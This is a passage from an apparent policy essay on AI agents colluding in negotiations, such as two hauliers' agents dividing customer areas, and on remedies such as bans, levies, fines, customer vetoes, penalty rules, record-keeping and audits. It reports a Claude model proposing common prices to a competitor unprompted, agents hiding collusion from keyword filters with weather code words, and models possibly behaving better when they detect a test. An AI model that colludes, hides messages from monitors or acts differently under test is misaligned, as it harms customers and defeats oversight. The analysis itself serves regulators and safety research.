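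Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, call this earlier choice the agent design game. They argue that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, should intervene in it. In one of their invented examples, two firms choose models for contract bargaining, and the second firm can also give its agent a market-price tool that strengthens its position. Each firm does best with a cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the second firm's payoff falls slightly to 3.85, but the first firm's rises to 4.62, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

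That total covers only the firms that choose the agents. A mediator with the same goal would steer the hauliers away from agents that count customers' losses, because 15–15 gives a higher total than 12–12. To protect the customers, the mediator would have to include their losses in the total.

A legislator or a model developer could instead set one weight for everybody. A firm would then not fall behind its rivals by sparing its customers, but it might still object that its agent had given up 3 points of its money. How much a principal loses when its agent is considerate depends on the deal. The loss was small in Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0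 to 1. Replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with the stronger Opus improved an agent's results six times as much. The considerate agents sometimes took a less suitable book so that everyone would receive one, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* However, the people they helped had their own agents in the market, so the experiment did not test consideration for outsiders.

### Loyalty to a client

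The constitution Anthropic has published for its Claude models distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from others, whose interests it should only take into account. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests. It may treat the other side's agent with suspicion if that agent shows ill intent.

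The chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The chapter generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what it is told to do. It also treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that a third party freely causes with Claude's help.

The constitution implies fairly clearly that Claude should refuse the area split. It ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness and compares Claude to an employee who follows reasonable instructions but not an order to act illegally. An agent that thought of the split by itself would have even less excuse. Loading lorries at night is harder to judge, because it may be lawful and the harm is moderate. The constitution also warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. It sets no numerical weight, so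 the model has to judge each case.

The constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, but they may behave differently. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to a competitor without being asked.

Anthropic is also working on what it calls "negotiating norms". NDTV Profit, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the company is considering how often an agent should consult its principal, and whether to use digitally signed documents that confirm the user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Such a document could help outsiders if it contained a line such as "no agreement on who serves which customers". B's agent could read that line and would have no reason to propose the split. But haulier A would include the line only if it wanted to or the law required it. For now, as Loupia points out, companies are setting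 the rules themselves.

### Forbidden terms

A ban on certain terms needs no weight and no estimate of the harm. If the hauliers' agents are barred from negotiating over customer areas, four packages remain. The best of these for the two firms together is 12–12, which also gives the highest total surplus.

A program can easily enforce such a ban if the agents choose from a fixed list of options. Albayaydh and Zhao built a layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent receives it. In their tests, the layer made bargaining outcomes less variable with both models. They designed it to protect the negotiating parties, but a similar filter could reject offers that divide customers.

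Terms written in free text are harder to check. The hauliers' agents might agree that A's lorries will use the depot only for deliveries in the north and B's only for deliveries in the south. This looks like a rule about the depot, but neither firm could then serve the whole region from there. A filter that searches for words such as "territory" would miss it. Catching it would require judging whether a clause stops either firm from competing for a customer, and a language model can get that wrong.

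Joint purchasing shows how close a useful agreement can be to a cartel. Suppose the two hauliers buy their fuel together.

| Clause | Effect on the hauliers' customers |
|---|---|
| The firms order together, each as much as it likes | Costs fall and competition continues |
| Each firm may order at most 1,000 litres a week | Limits how far the lorries can drive, and so how many jobs each firm can take |
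| Each firm reports its planned fuel use by route | Tells each firm where the other will compete |
| Both add the same fuel surcharge to their bills | Fixes part of the price |

Whether even these clauses cause harm depends on the circumstances. The 1,000-litre limit may be harmless if the supplier has only 2,000 litres to sell. The first clause may harm the supplier if the hauliers are its only large customers. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause harm if the partners together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. An agent could check these shares before agreeing to a deal, if someone had defined the two markets for it.

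### Levies, fines and rewards

A levy leaves a term available but makes the parties pay for the harm. With a levy of 12 on the split, the hauliers would gain 6, pay 12 and end up 6 worse off, so they would keep serving everyone.

Any levy above 6 would stop this split, but a levy equal to the harm would also stop other splits that reduce total surplus and allow those that raise it. Suppose a different split saved so many empty journeys that the firms gained 20. They would pay the levy of 12 and still be 8 better off, and the revenue could compensate the customers in full. If the levy were only 7, firms that gained 9 from a split would go ahead even though their customers lost 12.

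The tax on automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour follows the same principle. In their example with seven firms, each automated task costs the firm's rivals 30% of a wage in lost sales. A tax of that size would lower the share of tasks each firm automates from 65% to 35%, the level all seven would choose if they decided together. Unlike a voluntary agreement, the tax applies to every firm, so none can gain by staying out.

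The firms that know most about the harm have a reason to understate it. If the authority put the customers' loss at only 5 points, the hauliers would pay the levy and still split the areas. A levy is more practical for things that are easy to count, such as lorries entering a depot at night. If night loading is worth 2 points to the firms and harms the neighbours by 5, a levy of 5 stops it.

If the parties hide the harmful term, the authority can only fine those it catches. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for a penalty to deter collusion:

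p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. For the hauliers together, Δπ is 6. If the authority catches one split in four, the fine has to be at least 24. If it catches one in twenty, the fine has to be 120, which is four times what the firms gain from their whole depot agreement. They might not be able to pay it.

A promised payment can influence behaviour even if it is never made. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two firms prefer different message formats for their agents, but both lose if their choices don't match. The mediator recommends one format and promises a bonus to a firm that uses it if the other does not. Using that format is then each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator pays nothing.

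An authority could apply this idea to the hauliers by promising 4 points to any firm that reports a proposal to split the areas. B would gain 3 points by accepting A's proposal and 4 by reporting it, so A's agent would have no reason to propose the split. The authority would have to fine A more than 4 points, or the two firms could stage a proposal and share the reward. B could also invent a proposal, so the authority would need a reliable record of the messages.

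### A seat for the customers

An agent for the customers with a veto over the whole deal would reject all four packages that split the areas. But it could also use the veto to demand a share of gains that harm nobody. The 12–12 package is worth 24 points to the hauliers. If the three agents used payments to divide this equally, each side would get 8. Suppose each firm has to spend 9 points on the shared depot before the talks begin. It would expect to gain 3 if it negotiated only with the other firm, but to lose 1 if the customers' agent took part, in which case the firms would not build the depot. Economists call this hold-up, and it gets worse as more groups receive a veto.

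A narrower veto avoids most of the problem. If the customers' agent can refuse only a division of customers, it cannot block the rest of the contract. The hauliers could still offer to buy its consent, but they gain less from the split than the customers lose. But somebody has to decide which clauses the veto covers, which raises the same difficulties as forbidding terms.

The voting rules also matter, because if two of the three parties can pass a package, the two hauliers can outvote the customers. Klein and colleagues' single-text procedure, in which the parties vote on changes to a draft, protects the customers only if the first draft is harmless. If the draft already contains the split, both hauliers will vote against removing it. The customers' agent therefore needs the right to refuse the finished contract as well as the changes.

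Choosing a representative is difficult because customers disagree. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers live close to one of the firms and together gain 5 points from the split, because the local haulier would call more often. The other 400 lose 17 between them, so the customers as a whole still lose 12. An agent that followed the majority would accept the split, while one that added up gains and losses would reject it. The hauliers might also bribe the agent's operator. Nobody can appoint an agent for a competitor that does not exist yet, like the rival in Aghion and Bolton's contract.

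There is little evidence on whether language models could handle such talks. In Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments, two-party negotiations nearly always succeeded, but a task in which three parties had to divide something fairly succeeded 4.2% of the time, too rarely to give usable results.

Instead of bargaining, the customers could rely on a mediator that asks everyone what they would gain or lose and picks the package with the highest total surplus. If everyone answered honestly, it would pick 12–12. But the hauliers could claim that the split was worth 13 points to them instead of 6, and the mediator would pick it. They could also bypass the mediator and exchange messages directly, unless the law or the depot's owner required them to use it.

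A mediator that advises competitors can help them collude. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe one that tosses a coin and privately recommends the same message format to both firms, so each has an equal chance of getting the format it prefers. Neither firm gains by ignoring the advice. A similar mediator could tell haulier A to bid for new customers in odd weeks and haulier B in even weeks, so that they avoid bidding against each other.

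### Instructions to the agent

A prompt is the easiest protection to try. It could adapt the writing exercise that made German students more considerate of outsiders. Before the talks, the agent would list who else the deal affects and how those people's decisions might later affect its principal. This is still untested on AI agents, and it may do little for scattered customers who can't retaliate.

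Written bans have had mixed results, even within Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' quantity experiment. The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The ban lowered the average rating for two Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40, but two GPT-5 Mini agents averaged 2.93 without the ban and 3.60 with it.

### Public rules with penalties

The same researchers also tested what they call a governance graph. It is a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalty attached to each. It works as follows:

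1. A simple program, without a language model, checks each round's quantities for signs of collusion, such as firms that change output together, a product that one firm dominates, or a firm that concentrates on one product.
2. If the figures pass fixed thresholds, the program opens a case. A firm can go from good standing to a warning, then to a fine, then to suspension.
3. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, for example five rounds.
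4. A firm that keeps to the rules for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to reduce its penalty. Warnings and suspensions also expire.
5. Before every decision, both agents receive a notice with their status, the possible penalties and the way back to good standing.

The system can impose only the penalties in the file, and it never changes an agent's decision directly. Each condition had 90 runs.

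| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

With the public rules, the average rating fell in all six pairings of models. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not lasted long enough. Many agents therefore learned from being fined rather than simply reading the rules and obeying them.

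The results probably overstate how well such a system would work elsewhere. The researchers judged success by specialisation and concentration, which are two of the signs that trigger a penalty. An agent that stayed just below the thresholds would avoid fines and get a good rating, whatever its customers paid. The researchers had also adjusted the penalties in trial runs of the same kind of market, though the 90 runs in the table came afterwards. The lower profits may partly reflect the fines, so they are a poor measure of what customers gained. A suspension also leaves customers with only one seller for a while.

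The firms in the experiment had no contracts and exchanged no messages, and the researchers say negotiation has yet to be tested. Every quantity was also public. To use the system on the hauliers, an authority would need to know how many jobs each firm takes in each half of the region. It would also have to allow for innocent reasons why a haulier might work mostly in one half, such as having its garage there.

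### What an investigator could find

A 2026 PYMNTS article argues that private bargaining between agents makes collusion harder to detect than algorithmic pricing does. Sellers' prices are public, so an authority can examine them, but two agents bargaining over the last seat on a flight may reach a cartel-like result through messages that nobody records and that people may be unable to read.

The argument is strong for one-off deals like the airline seat. A lasting division of customers is harder to hide, because customers in the north would stop getting quotes from B. An authority could compare how many customers received two quotes before and after the depot contract. Computers can also store the agents' messages much more easily than anyone could record two managers talking at dinner, but someone has to be required to keep them.

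Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* includes a duty to keep records among the proposals it collects. Records may be of little use if the agents use coded language. Ghaemi describes agents that began to talk about the weather after they were penalized for open collusion. "Sunny" meant that prices should stay where they were, and "partly cloudy" meant that they should rise. Keyword filters missed the code, but comparing the messages with later prices revealed it. Investigators therefore need data on outcomes as well as transcripts.

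Firms could also alter their records. A partial remedy is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short string that changes if anyone edits the text. The text can stay private until an investigation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use such fingerprints to prove which version of the rules was in force. A fingerprint can't show that the record was complete, since the agents may have communicated through another channel.

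In the United States, a plaintiff also has to get access to the record. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, explain that plaintiffs could once use suggestive evidence, such as unusual prices, to obtain companies' internal documents through the court. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, they have needed plausible evidence of an agreement first. Chassang and Ortner think statistical screens can help plaintiffs meet this standard. In 1994, for example, William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, and their work helped start a landmark lawsuit. If the evidence is too weak for a trial, an authority can still help new competitors enter the market or negotiate a consent order, in which a firm promises to stop a practice without admitting guilt.

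A screen for contracts could look for payments that are too large for the service they supposedly cover, or for data reports that a shared depot doesn't need. Most of the contracts it flags might be harmless, because harmful contracts are probably rare. The classifier in the vending-machine study missed three of seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged one of 43 others. If a screen with the same error rates checked 1,000 contracts, 20 of which divided customers, it would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless contracts.

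### Audits and certificates

An authority could examine the agents before firms use them, instead of searching through finished deals. Ghaemi proposes agents that are verifiably competitive, with limits built into their goals and open rules for how they communicate. Such an agent might be certified to set prices or sign contracts.

Bichler and colleagues conclude from their pricing experiments that an auditor would have to look at more than the model and its prompt, because prices were high or low depending on how the sellers had set up their agents. The auditor would also need to know what data on rivals the agent receives, how often it acts and what it remembers. A certificate would lose its value as soon as the firm connected the agent to a new data source. The set-up with low prices also needed fewer calls to the language model, so some firms might choose it because it is cheaper.

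Software can also behave well only during tests. Chassang and Ortner note that Volkswagen's cars had software that lowered emissions under test conditions but not in normal driving. A language model might likewise recognise that a test market is artificial and behave better in it. Surprise tests with real data and checks on the deals an agent makes after certification would help.

According to Realtid, Anthropic's report on Project Swap compares AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, and with brokers and advisers who have to pass licensing exams. The report suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. This would protect the client but not necessarily outsiders, because an agent could pass by recognising that haulier A wants as much profit as possible, and then propose the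 split.

### When protection costs too much

The simplest rule would be to forbid the agents of competing firms to negotiate at all. Compare its effect on the hauliers with a ban on the split alone:

| Rule | A | B | Customers | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15 | 15 | −12 | 18 |
| No agreement on customer areas | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| No negotiation between competitors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

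Banning all talks protects the customers just as well as the narrower rule does, but it destroys 24 points of gains that harm nobody. Total surplus is then lower than with no protection. Firms might avoid all talks on their own if they could not predict which agreements an authority would punish. They would then also give up arrangements that help outsiders, such as sharing half-empty lorries, which reduces traffic.

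Automatic blocking has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the screen that flagged 34 contracts also blocked them, stopping the 11 splits would raise total surplus by 66 points, or 6 points each. But if the 23 harmless contracts were all as valuable as sharing half-empty lorries, which is worth 7 points, blocking them would lower the surplus by 161. If a person reviewed each flagged contract instead and always decided correctly, and each review used up 1 point, the gain would be 66 − 34 = 32 points. Reviews also take time, and waiting for them removes some of the speed that makes agents attractive. Anthropic notes that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and that agents may soon deal with one another more often than with people.

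Keeping records puts the firms' privacy at risk. The transcript of a depot negotiation may contain each firm's reservation value, its costs and its plans for growth. A firm that obtained its rival's transcripts could bargain harder next time. Publishing all transcripts might also help cartels, because members could check whether the others were keeping their promises. An authority could limit these risks by leaving the records sealed with the firms or an independent keeper, and opening them only when the outcomes look suspicious.
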